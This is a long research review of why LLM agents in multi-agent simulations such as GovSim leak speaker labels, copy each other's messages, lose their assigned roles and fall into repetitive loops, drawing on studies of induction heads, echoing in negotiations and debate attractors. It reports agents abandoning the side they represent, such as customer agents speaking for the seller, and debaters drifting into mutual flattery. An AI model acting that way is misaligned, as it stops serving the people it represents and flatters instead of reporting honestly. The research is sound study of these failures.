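The larger models may still fail occasionally, despite the zeros in the table. Most of the percentages match whole numbers out of 260, or 26 answers per game, so Phi-4's 0.4% would be a single answer. If a model makes no errors in 260 independent attempts, its true error rate could still be about 1%. Answers within a game aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. At 1% per message, a GovSim run with ten messages a month for twelve months would have about a 70% chance of at least one malformed message, since $1 - 0.99^{120}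 \approx 0.70$. If leaks encourage further leaks, a single one may affect a whole month's discussion.

All ten models came out between July 2023 and January 2025. Current models probably follow such formats more reliably, but there seem to be no published rates for leaked next-speaker labels in models from 2025 or 2026. Even studies that use GovSim report other measures. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used it to test GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and two other models, and reported survival, gains, inequality and over-usage, none of which counts malformed messages. The tests also used a temperature of 0.8, at which a model can produce a misspelled label that greedy decoding would not choose.

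In *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio et al. (2026) tested Phi-4 and several small reasoning models in GovSim. They found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B could sustain the shared resource. This is encouraging for a model of its size, but the result depends only on the agents' catches.

Some newer experiments avoid free-form labels. The prompt in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) requires agents to reply only in valid JSON, a format that puts each piece of information in a named field. A program can automatically detect replies that break this format, but a model can still write "Next speaker: Luke" inside a valid message field.

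## Why does one agent copy another agent's message?

An agent can reproduce another agent's whole message, as Jack did with Emma's proposal in the trash scenario. An earlier message, like an earlier prompt label, is a pattern that the model can continue. Sometimes an agent takes over its partner's role, with or without copying the wording. Copying a message and taking over a role can look alike in a transcript, but they seem to have partly different causes.

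### Copying from the prompt

The models in these experiments are transformers, neural networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. If token B came after token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat on the mat" more likely.

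This takes two heads in different layers of the network. Suppose Kate has proposed "I suggest 8 tons each", and the model has so far written "I suggest" for Jack:

1. A head in an earlier layer attaches to each token some information about the token before it, so Kate's "8" is marked as coming after "suggest".
2. The induction head searches for tokens marked as coming after the current token, "suggest", and finds Kate's "8".
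3. It raises the score of "8" as Jack's next token.
4. Once "8" is part of Jack's message, the same steps favor "tons", and then "each".

The rule works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorized in training.

These steps explain how a copy continues, but not how it starts. Olsson and colleagues found that the same heads can complete looser patterns, where the earlier token is only similar to the current one. In a GovSim transcript, "Jack:" resembles "Kate:", so a loose match could make the model more likely to start Jack's message the way Kate's started. This is plausible, but there seem to be no published tests of it on GovSim transcripts.

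Copying is more likely when the messages in a transcript are short and similar. If four agents have all written "I suggest 8 tons each", every earlier use of "suggest" makes the same continuation more likely. If the earlier messages instead followed "suggest" with "8 tons", "a rotation" and "that Luke explains", each would make a different continuation more likely.

The temperature setting also affects whether a copy continues. If the model has a 95% chance of continuing a copy at each token, it will reproduce a 20-token message word for word 36% of the time, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. At 99% per token, it will do so 82% of the time. GovSim uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so even a 40% chance is enough if every alternative is less likely. The copy then continues until another token becomes more likely.

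Experiments show that induction heads matter for picking up patterns, but nobody has traced a copied turn in a discussion back to them. When Olsson and colleagues switched off these heads in small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test on somewhat larger models, which had to predict artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than before, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

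Researchers couldn't fix copied turns by removing induction heads, because agents need the same copying ability to get names and numbers right. For example, if Kate sets a limit of 8 tons, Luke can't accept it unless the model can reproduce the 8.

Two agents can also write matching messages without any copying. In standard GovSim, the fishermen all run on the same model with nearly identical prompts, so their messages can come out nearly the same. Jack might have written the same proposal even if Kate had never spoken.

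### Do models copy more than people do?

People also pick up each other's words and phrasing, so some overlap is normal. To measure how much, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, replaced one speaker in human dialogues with a model. They used 707 everyday conversations, 1,000 film dialogues and 1,000 radio interviews. They gave each model at least the first five turns, had it write the next one, and compared that turn with what the person had said.

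One study tested eight Llama and Gemma models, each in a pretrained version, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. In 79% of the model and dataset combinations, the model reused significantly more words from the previous turn than the person had.

Instruction-tuned models generally copied less than their pretrained versions, which suggests that training models to be helpful doesn't cause the copying. Names were an exception, as the instruction-tuned models repeated them more often than people did. Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretrained models fit closely to whatever text they receive, whereas instruction tuning encourages models to add new information.

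Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalyzed the everyday conversations for grammar instead of words. Every instruction-tuned model shared more grammatical patterns with the previous turn than the human reply or its own pretrained version did. This may not contradict the result for words, because a reply that contains more patterns has more chances to overlap with any sentence. The instruction-tuned replies also overlapped more with sentences from unrelated conversations.

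Eberstadt found that, among replies with the same number of patterns, those from instruction-tuned models had about 40% lower odds of reusing a pattern from the previous turn. This comparison is only descriptive, since tuning changes how much a model writes. The instruction-tuned replies were also closer in meaning to the previous turn in all eight pairs of models. Together, the two studies suggest that tuning keeps a model on its partner's subject without making it more likely to repeat its partner's sentences.

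Neither study involved a group or two models talking to each other. Each human turn in these dialogues added new wording, which an agent can't count on when all the other speakers are agents too.

### Chat roles and a suspicious result

An orchestrator must also assign each message to a block of the chat format. GovSim pastes the transcript into a prompt, but some programs store every agent's message as an assistant message, which can leave the history with no user message.

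Østerbye, in *The Turn-Taking Assumption*, tested whether this matters with a simple sum. The history contained "aaa is 2", "bbb is 3", and a request for only the final result of aaa + bbb. He kept these statements the same and changed who appeared to have made them. For each arrangement, he ran 28 models from seven providers seven times each at temperature 0, for a total of 196 attempts.

| Who made the statements | Correct | Wrong | Technical error |
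|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The user, with the assistant replying "OK" in between | 188 | 8 | 0 |
| The user, with no replies in between | 177 | 10 | 9 |
| The assistant | 0 | 196 | 0 |
| The assistant, followed by "?" from the user | 182 | 7 | 7 |

In the third arrangement, every recorded answer repeated the last message in the history instead of answering it. At face value, a single question mark from the user determines whether the model gives the correct sum or copies a turn.

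However, the third row is suspiciously uniform. One model, Refuel-LLM-V2, answered correctly when the roles alternated but returned a technical error in all 14 attempts with the second and fourth arrangements, apparently because it couldn't accept histories in which the roles didn't alternate. The all-assistant history doesn't alternate either, yet the results show no errors for it. Østerbye's printed code reads each answer from the object that stores the conversation. If no new reply arrived, the program may have read back the last assistant message, which was the question. In that case the echo came from the software rather than the models.

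A log of the raw replies from each provider would settle this. Without one, the 0 out of 196 is weak evidence about language models, especially because the paper appears not to have been peer reviewed and language models wrote most of its text from Østerbye's results. His advice to end every history with a user message is still sensible and easy to follow. The second row is more useful for group discussions, because an agent often receives several consecutive messages from others, and most of the models handled that without trouble.

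### Early reports of lost roles

Researchers noticed both copying and role loss as soon as they let chat models talk to each other. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired two agents, both running on GPT-3.5-turbo. One played a user who gives instructions, such as a stock trader who wants a trading program, and the other an assistant who carries them out, such as a programmer. There were 50 roles for each side and ten tasks for each pair of roles, which produced 25,000 conversations.

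CAMEL describes four recurring failures in conversations between a user agent and an assistant agent. In role flipping, the assistant starts giving instructions and the user follows them. The assistant may also copy the user's instruction without flipping roles. In a "flake reply", the assistant promises to do something and never does it. Finally, the two agents can get stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye. A whole group can get stuck in the same kind of loop.

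Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to prevent these failures. Both agents' instructions included "Never flip roles!", and the assistant had to begin each answer with "Solution:" and end it with "Next request." The program stopped a conversation if the assistant gave an instruction. All four failures still appeared in the conversations. CAMEL's account of these problems includes examples of each but no rates, so it doesn't show how often they happen.

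*Under the Surface* (2024), a later study, tried to detect role flips automatically from the labels. It counts a flip if "Instruction:" appears in the assistant's message or "Solution:" in the user's, unless a message contains both. An assistant that copied the user's instruction along with its label would therefore count as having flipped roles, although Li and colleagues treat copying and role flipping as separate failures. The check would also miss an assistant that gave orders under the heading "Solution:".

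Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, studied groups of five instead of pairs. Each agent, again running on GPT-3.5-turbo, represented a country and answered a question from international opinion surveys, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. The researchers dropped agents whose answers didn't fit the survey results for their country. The remaining agents were told either to collaborate or to debate. They discussed the question under a moderator and then answered it again in private.

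Baltaji and colleagues looked for three kinds of inconsistency:

- Conformity means going along with the others in the discussion while giving a different answer in private both before and after. The researchers also tracked lasting changes of opinion. In debates where one agent disagreed with the other four, that agent changed its private answer 46% of the time, and 88% of those changes were to the group's answer.
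- Confabulation means ending with an opinion that the agent didn't hold before and that nobody put forward in the discussion. It accounted for 1.1% of final answers after debates and 1.64% after collaboration.
- Impersonation means claiming another nationality. It occurred about once in 200 messages during collaboration. For debates, the paper gives both 0.018% and one in 2,000, but the rate is far lower on either figure.

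Group pressure explains only part of the 46%. When all five agents agreed from the start, 14.5% still gave a different private answer after the debate, so some answers were unstable even without disagreement. Having an ally also made little difference. Agents in a minority of two still changed their answers 44% of the time, whereas in classic experiments with people a single ally greatly reduces conformity. Baltaji and colleagues point out that a model has no clear boundary between its own role and what the others say, because both are text in the same prompt.

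Their example of impersonation shows how copying and role loss can combine. The Bulgarian agent opens its message with "As the Bulgarian agent", and the Italian agent opens with "As the Italian agent". The Spanish agent later uses the same opening but names the wrong country, arguing for Ukraine's membership "As the French agent". It copied only the form of the opening and wrote new arguments, but the mistake was enough for the Polish agent's summary to credit those arguments to France.

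### Echoing between buyers and sellers

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025; accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations) is the largest study of role loss. It defines echoing as an agent abandoning its assigned identity and mirroring its partner's. An agent can do this without repeating its partner's wording. In one conversation about batteries, the buyer drew up a formal offer to supply 100,000 of them at $3.20 each, though no earlier message contained such an offer.

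Other cases come close to copying. In a hotel booking, the hotel's agent wrote "You're all set, Mr. Smith!" and listed the reservation details. The customer's agent replied with nearly the same confirmation, also addressed to Mr. Smith, and added that "we" looked forward to welcoming him to the hotel.

Shekkizhar and colleagues had language model agents negotiate as customer and seller over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each side had private goals and tools. The hotel customer's goal, for example, was to get a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150, with a point for each dollar saved. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer, made from different models and reasoning settings, with three versions of the seller, for a total of 66 configurations. They also varied the instructions, and collected more than 2,500 conversations. They then used GPT-4o to label whether an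 agent had lost its role in each completed conversation, which agent it was and where the lapse began.

They report echoing rates from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the kind of negotiation. Some rates for a single kind of negotiation fall slightly outside that range:

| Model playing the customer | Echoing rate |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the negotiation |
| GPT-4o | 17–58%, depending on the negotiation |
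| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the negotiation |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the negotiation |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |

Reasoning before answering helped only a little: reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% without reasoning. More reasoning effort made practically no difference. The researchers also tested a medical consultation, which involves no price negotiation. Only GPT-5, the Gemini models and Llama 3.1 8B echoed there, at rates between 2% and 30%. In one case, the agent playing the patient began interpreting its own blood sugar readings for the doctor.

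The exact rates of echoing depend on which model judges the conversations. People who reviewed 150 conversations agreed with GPT-4o 91% of the time, but when four models judged the same sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of it and GPT-4.1 in 46%. The differences between customer models are large enough to hold despite this variation, but a single figure such as 32.8% is less certain than it looks.

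Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. The stage of the conversation may matter too. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so echoing typically began about two turns before the end, when the agents were settling the deal. In both hotel examples they print, a customer confirms a booking, which is normally the hotel's job. Adding several turns of small talk before the negotiation could help separate the effects of length and stage, by showing whether echoing then starts earlier in the deal.

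An agent that slips out of its role doesn't always lose money. The customer who confirmed Mr. Smith's room did so after the hotel had made the booking, too late to change the price. In a car sale, the seller asked $35,500 for the car and $500 for a backup camera. The buyer started talking like a dealer and offered to "include the backup camera for you" for a total of $35,000. The seller accepted, so the buyer paid $1,000 less than the seller had asked for the car and camera together.

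The most effective remedy was to have each agent fill in a form with a short description of its role, followed by its message, and to pass on only the message. Echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations, all using GPT or Claude Sonnet models. The form probably helps because the model writes its role immediately before its message, so the reminder is always among the most recent tokens. The researchers couldn't test the form on Gemini models, which had some of the highest rates, so the 9% shouldn't be read as a drop from 70%.

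An earlier fix caused a new problem. Every few turns, the program added a reminder of the agent's identity to the end of the agent's own last message in its history. The model then began to write the reminder itself, so the reminder spread in the same way as a leaked label. One customer agent, which was still talking like hotel staff, ended a message to the hotel with the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction" and the sentence "You are a customer agent."

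### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Prompt design has some effect. When Baltaji and colleagues told agents to debate instead of collaborate, impersonation became at least ten times rarer with the same model. But clearer instructions don't solve the problem. Shekkizhar and colleagues told some customer agents that they represented only the customer's interests and weren't responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed at least 64% of the time.

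Ambiguity in their prompts may also have contributed. The shortest version describes the role only as "You are a customer agent", which could easily suggest customer service, and promises the agent a commission. The longer versions say that the agent is booking a room, so this ambiguity can't explain all of the echoing.

Echoing doesn't require an unusual order of chat roles either, since the agents in these negotiations took turns normally. It may matter more whose words arrive as user messages. A chat model learns in training that the user is the person it serves. In a negotiation between two agents, the partner's messages presumably arrive as user messages, so the model may treat the partner as its client. One customer agent wrote in its printed reasoning that "the user wants me to book a hotel room" and planned to report back to the user, though the hotel agent was the only other party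 in the conversation. Another customer agent told the hotel, "I've saved that offer for you." A hotel employee might say this, but so might a booking assistant that has mistaken the hotel for its client.

This explanation overlaps with the idea that models copy each other because they are trained to be agreeable. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that models learn to act as helpful service staff and return to that role when they are supposed to play customers. They found that customers echoed more often than sellers, but they tested 22 versions of the customer against only three sellers, which they chose partly because those models rarely echoed. A fairer test would have each model play both roles equally often. Agreeableness seems a poor explanation for verbatim copying, because Blevins and colleagues found more word reuse in models that had not yet been instruction-tuned.

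Model weakness doesn't explain echoing well. Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller than the leading commercial models of 2025, yet it echoed much less than Gemini 2.5 Flash in the negotiations. Its lower rate could partly result from the decision to judge only completed conversations, which excludes any that a weaker model failed to finish. In the medical consultation, it had the highest echoing rate of any model. Still, OpenAI's o3 lost its role in the battery negotiation even with a high reasoning setting, so capability alone doesn't prevent echoing.

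Jack's copy of Emma's proposal needs a different mix of explanations, and the best candidates are copying from the prompt and near-identical prompts. The five housemates all have the same role, as do the five fishermen, so an agent can copy another's message without switching roles, as a customer would by speaking as a salesman. Jack also didn't confuse his facts with Emma's, since he gave his own number.

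A researcher could separate these causes by regenerating Jack's message from altered transcripts. If Jack makes the same proposal in the same words after Emma's message is removed, the two agents share a habit. If the researcher rewords Emma's message and Jack's wording changes with it, Jack is copying from the transcript. Moving Emma's unchanged message from the user block to the assistant block would show whether the chat format also contributes.

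## Why do long discussions end in the same repeated text?

A group can recover from a copied turn like Jack's, but a loop is harder to escape because each repetition makes the next one more likely. A loop can start inside a single message or build up between agents until they all write much the same thing.

### Repetition inside one message

In the invented discussion after the first harvest, Luke writes "Let's keep the lake healthy for everyone" four times before anyone else repeats it. After the second time, the text the model continues contains two examples of what follows "Let's keep the". The same induction heads that help one agent copy another can then help Luke repeat himself.

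Greedy decoding, which GovSim uses, makes such loops more likely. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2, an early language model, often got stuck repeating itself when the program searched for the most probable text, but rarely when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities.

People also don't typically write the most probable text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, ten heads is the single most likely sequence of ten tosses, but it comes up only 0.6% of the time, and nearly all sequences include some tails. Human writing likewise contains plenty of words to which a model would give a low probability, and greedy decoding never picks them.

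Holtzman and colleagues also gave the model phrases such as "I don't know" repeated many times, and the probability of the phrase rose with each repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect for whole sentences. The effect was strongest for sentences that were already likely, so a general remark about a healthy lake should loop more easily than a specific complaint about Luke's 15 tons.

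If the chance of repeating a sentence once more stayed at $r$, the model would repeat it another $r/(1-r)$ times on average, which is once at 50% and 19 times at 95%. But the chance rises as the loop goes on, so once a sentence has been repeated a few times, the model can keep repeating it until the message reaches its length limit, even with random sampling.

With greedy decoding, a loop can become permanent if it fills the limited amount of text a model can take in at a time. The model then receives the same text after each cycle and continues it in the same way. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, so these experiments are better evidence of how loops work than of how often they happen now.

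### Identical messages without copying

Agents can also write the same message without influencing one another. Suppose five agents receive the same prompt, and the model answers with message A 90% of the time and message B 10% of the time. Any two agents both write A with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and both write B with probability $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so they match 82% of the time. All five match about 59% of the time, since $0.9^5 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.59$.

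The 82% is an example of a collision probability. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, define it as

$$\mathrm{Coll}(q) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)^2,$$

where $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces output $y$ from prompt $x$. They relate it to entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{Coll}(q) \ge \exp(-H(q)), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\ln q(y \mid x).$$

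In the example, the entropy is about 0.33, so the collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs match, must be at least 0.72. This minimum rises as the entropy falls.

Lowering the temperature makes agents more likely to produce the same text. If a single token decides between A and B, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of A from 90% to nearly 99%. Two agents then choose the same token 98% of the time, and all five do so 94% of the time. With greedy decoding and identical prompts, they would always match if not for a small amount of randomness in the software.

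Long messages are much less likely than short ones to match by chance. If two agents have an 82% chance of generating the same token at every step, they will write the same 20-token message only about 2% of the time. When sampled messages of that length are identical, the likely reasons are copying or a model that gives one wording a very high probability.

Further training can create such a preference. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train a model to solve mathematics problems in one attempt. They then gave it up to five attempts and told it to try again after each wrong answer. On about 70% of the problems it never solved, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times.

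They saw the same tendency in models that others had trained. The share of answers that a model hadn't already given fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in one model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion. But the collision formula assumes independent attempts, and these models could use their earlier answers in the prompt, so some of the repeats may be copies.

The agents in GovSim receive slightly different prompts, because they have different names and memories and later speakers see a longer transcript. These differences may be too small to matter when the model strongly favors one message. If all five agents propose 10 tons each, a researcher may have collected the same answer five times rather than five separate judgements.

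### Two models with nothing to discuss

In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) let Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B exchange text without any instructions. Both are pretrained models without chat training. Mistral received an opening sentence and continued it by up to 50 tokens. Llama received only that continuation and added its own. They continued this way for 25 turns, with one output from each model per turn.

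The researchers tried 50 opening sentences, ten each from news articles, novels, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a list written by GPT-4o. They judged that 35 of the 50 led to a repetitive loop within the 25 turns. Some loops began early and others only in the last few turns, but most lasted until the end.

One exchange began with a sentence about train stations at night and moved on to coffee shops. It then turned into "I like to go to the local grocery store", followed by the same sentence about the pharmacy, the post office, the library and the bank. Some of the 15 exchanges that avoided a loop were also incoherent, jumping to computer code or lists of numbers.

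A small risk at each step is enough to produce this result. If every output had a 2.4% chance of starting a loop and loops never ended, about 70% of exchanges would be in a loop within 50 outputs, because $1 - 0.976^{50} \approx 0.70$, and about 21% of ten-message discussions would end in one. The real risk probably isn't constant, but the calculation shows why length matters so much when loops are easier to enter than to leave.

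The 21% can't be applied to GovSim because the setups differ. Pretrained models continue a text rather than reply to it, so their exchange was closer to one long passage than to a discussion. Each model also received only the previous output, so once a loop filled those 50 tokens, the next model had nothing else to continue. An agent in GovSim also receives the rules, its memories and the mayor's report, any of which could lead it back to discussing the lake. However, the transcript it receives also includes every earlier repetition from that month's discussion.

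### Debates that end in compliments

Chat models can also fall into loops when they are given a topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models hold 20-turn debates on 20 policy questions, such as whether college should be free. One model had to support the proposal and the other had to oppose it. The pairs were either two copies of one model or two different models.

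The researchers compared successive messages with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Identical texts score 1. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the score rose during the debates and settled at around 0.67 to 0.85. For Grok and Claude, it rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2.

The high-scoring discussions were also very polite. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began by complimenting each other's arguments and ended up exchanging little but compliments. Gemini kept praising GPT's "thoughtfulness and dedication", and GPT kept thanking Gemini for the "enriching exchange". In another debate, two copies of Nemotron repeated slogans word for word.

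The agents increasingly agreed with each other even though they had opposite assignments. A language model scored agreement in the messages from -1 (rejection) to 1 (endorsement), and the average rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last few. Over the same period, the share of rebuttal in the messages fell from about 16% to 6%.

Ko and Geiping describe the endings as attractors, a mathematical term for sets of states that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays near. To look for attractors, they converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Each model's final messages formed their own region. The regions also appeared when they removed the assigned sides and when they repeated selected debates, so neither the roles nor chance in a single run can explain them.

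The regions are broad, however. Messages on different topics were less spread out at the end of the debates than at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, but more spread out for Claude, Grok, Nemotron and GPT-4.1 nano. An attractor in this sense is a recognizable way of talking, and debates that reach it don't necessarily end in the same text.

Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to comment on the conversation itself. In a debate about banning cell phones in schools, it pointed out that it and Gemini Flash-Lite had moved from debating to solving a problem together, and asked whether they were merely reinforcing their consensus. Gemini praised this as a critical insight. Haiku later accurately described how Gemini kept absorbing each of its objections, but Gemini agreed with that too, which continued the loop.

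Pairing different models changed the endings by an amount that depended on the pair. Ko and Geiping measured how much closer two models' final messages came with

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{distance when the two models debate each other}}{\text{distance when each debates a copy of itself}}.$$

$C$ averaged 23.6%. It reached 68.0% for the pair GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended about as far apart as they started. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. A mixed group could therefore drift towards the habits of one influential model.

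### Simulated chats and human chats

People also agree, thank each other and return to the same subject, so a fair test of repetition has to compare models with people. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,400 chats among 2 to 32 participants, using eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families. Participants spoke in a fixed rotation, and each had a character description and a topic. Chats of up to five participants ran for at most 30 messages.

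Successive messages in the simulated chats were significantly more similar in meaning than those in human chats ($p < 0.0001$), and this held for every model. The two reasoning models and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model scored slightly lower than the rest but still higher than the human chats. Similarity tended to increase over the 30 messages. Words from the opening message had a lasting influence. For example, if the first speaker mentioned a park, the others kept suggesting things to do there.

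The agents' instructions even told them to answer "Stay silent" if their contribution would be repetitive or irrelevant, or if the topic seemed finished. By contrast, under most GovSim-style prompts, an agent that gets the turn has to write something.

Bian and colleagues' comparison with human conversation has weaknesses. They call their human data group chats, but it comes from two collections of conversations between pairs of crowd workers. Their separate comparison for each model is fairer because it used simulated chats with two participants rather than larger groups. However, the simulated messages had to be two or three sentences long, and people's one-line replies may differ more in meaning simply because they are short.

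With Llama 3.1 8B, successive messages became less similar as groups grew from two to four participants, then more similar in larger groups. The researchers suggest that participants in large groups may echo one another more. But they also let larger groups talk for longer, up to 150 messages for 32 participants. Similarity increased with the length of a chat, so the rise in larger groups could come from more speakers, more messages or both.

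### Three agents for a thousand rounds

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran much longer conversations with newer models. In the main experiment, three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds without a topic, task or role. Each agent received recent messages and older ones retrieved from memory. The researchers ran the experiment three times each with Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

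They split each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and measured the cosine distance between the blocks' embeddings. The distance is 0 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. On average, the second half of a conversation was only 0.19 away from its first ten rounds. The conversations moved away from their starting point early, then largely stopped.

Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse, meaning that the conversations cover a narrow range of meanings even though the agents keep using new words. This differs from the degenerate repetition in the fishery example, where every speaker sends the same sentence. An agent can reword one idea for hundreds of rounds, and a search for duplicate text would not detect it.

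"Collapse" may be too strong a word for the change over time. A separate score for the variety of meanings within a conversation fell by only 0.020 between the early and late rounds. On the same type of score, the gap between the models and human Reddit discussions matched for topic and length was 0.313. The two figures come from pieces of text of different sizes, but they suggest that the models' conversations had little variety from the start and lost a bit more as they went on.

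Kong and colleagues' vocabulary results seem to contradict Ko and Geiping's. Kong and colleagues found more words but a narrow range of meanings, while Ko and Geiping found that the variety of words in each message fell and similarity in meaning stayed flat or decreased. Part of the explanation is that Kong and colleagues counted all the different words used since the beginning. That total can't go down, and agents could repeat themselves almost completely and still raise it with an occasional new word. The settings also differ, because a debate has a topic it can drift away from.

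#### Attempts to broaden the conversation

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of changes, usually in three runs of 200 rounds each. They varied the temperature, message length, memory, prompts and number of agents. They also combined different models, used versions with weaker safety training and inserted random disturbances every 30 rounds.

Raising the temperature made the conversations worse. Between temperatures 0 and 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the distance its conversations moved from their starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and separate runs became almost indistinguishable by meaning. At temperature 2, the model picks unlikely tokens so often that its text can turn into a jumble, and a program that compares meanings may score different jumbles as similar.

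None of the changes produced a statistically reliable increase in variety within conversations. One change, using a version of Qwen-7B that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to produce diverse output, did make separate runs differ more from each other. This measured diversity rose because each run got stuck repeating a different sequence of nonsense, as the researchers found when they read the transcripts.

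Some of the changes may have helped, even though none produced a reliable improvement. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit because it used only three runs per condition and a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Kong and colleagues also point out that they tested only one or a few versions of each method.

#### What causes the narrowing?

Chat models may be too eager to agree, but this doesn't seem to be necessary for a conversation to stop developing. Kong and colleagues altered Llama 3 8B's internal activity to reduce its measured tendency to comply by 58%, and the conversations remained just as narrow. Versions of other models with weaker safety training behaved similarly. Agreeableness may still explain the compliments in Ko and Geiping's debates.

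A second agent doesn't seem necessary either. When a single model was repeatedly given its own output, its text also moved away from the starting point and then changed more slowly. This is unsurprising, because a model receives another agent's message only as more text to continue.

The researchers also found that some induction heads in Llama 3 8B became more active as the conversations went on. In 759 cases where such a head picked out an earlier sequence, the token that would continue that sequence scored 3.92 points higher on average than comparable tokens. At temperature 1, a lead of that size makes a token about 50 times as likely, since $\exp(3.92) \approx 50$. The continuing token was the model's top prediction in 61% of the cases.

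This brings the research on induction heads closer to actual discussions than the tests on artificial sequences did. It doesn't prove that these heads cause the narrowing, because they would also have more to copy in a conversation that had become repetitive for another reason. Kong and colleagues describe feedback from earlier text as a possible mechanism.

### Would a discussion about fishing end the same way?

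The four experiments differ from GovSim in what the agents had to do and what text they received.

| Experiment | Task | Text available to each speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Maiti and colleagues | None | The other model's last output |
| Ko and Geiping | Debate a policy question | The debate so far |
| Bian and colleagues | Chat about a topic in character | The chat so far |
| Kong and colleagues, main experiment | None | Recent messages and retrieved memories |
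| GovSim | Manage a shared lake | The rules, the agent's memories and this month's discussion |

The school-uniform debate ended in repetition, so having a topic isn't enough to prevent it. But nothing in that debate depended on what the two agents wrote, and neither learned anything new during it. In GovSim, by contrast, the fish stock and the catches change from month to month, and a bad agreement can destroy the fishery. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their chats had no goal or conflict, and leave open how agents would behave when competing for resources.

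Kong and colleagues come closest to testing this. Their prompt asking for structured coordination didn't reliably increase variety, and their random disturbances didn't help either. The mayor's monthly report might still help, because a report that Luke took 15 tons gives the agents something specific to discuss, while a random disturbance gives them no reason to change course.

Repetition can also be reasonable. Once five fishermen have agreed on a sustainable limit of 10 tons, they have good reason to keep confirming it. They would still score badly on Kong and colleagues' measure, because their conversations would cover a narrow range of meanings. The agreement becomes suspicious if the agents still write the same thing after the situation has changed. A researcher could test this by lowering the stock in the mayor's report from 100 tons to 60 and checking whether anyone proposes a smaller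 catch.

GovSim's monthly discussions are also shorter than most of these conversations, and each starts with a fresh transcript, which clears out leaked labels and should interrupt many loops. But the agents' notes carry over, so if all five write that they "must keep the lake healthy for everyone", that sentence will already be in every agent's prompt when the next discussion starts.

Two features of GovSim increase the risk of repetition. In its standard version, one model plays every agent, as in the debates between copies of a model that Ko and Geiping used to identify the attractors. It also uses greedy decoding, while Maiti and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and Kong and colleagues normally used 0.9. Kong and colleagues' conversations varied more in meaning at temperature 0 than at temperature 2, but that result doesn't measure how often agents repeat exact sentences, which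 is the problem greedy decoding is most likely to cause.

The evidence on recent models is mixed. GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 took part in the thousand-round conversations, and Kong and colleagues found no sign that more capable models avoided the narrowing. But the clearest word-for-word loops come from older pretrained models and from small or inexpensive chat models. Ko and Geiping ran Claude Opus 4.5, the largest Claude model in their study, for only ten turns because of its cost. There seem to be no published figures on how often the leading models of 2026 repeat whole messages in discussions that have a task.

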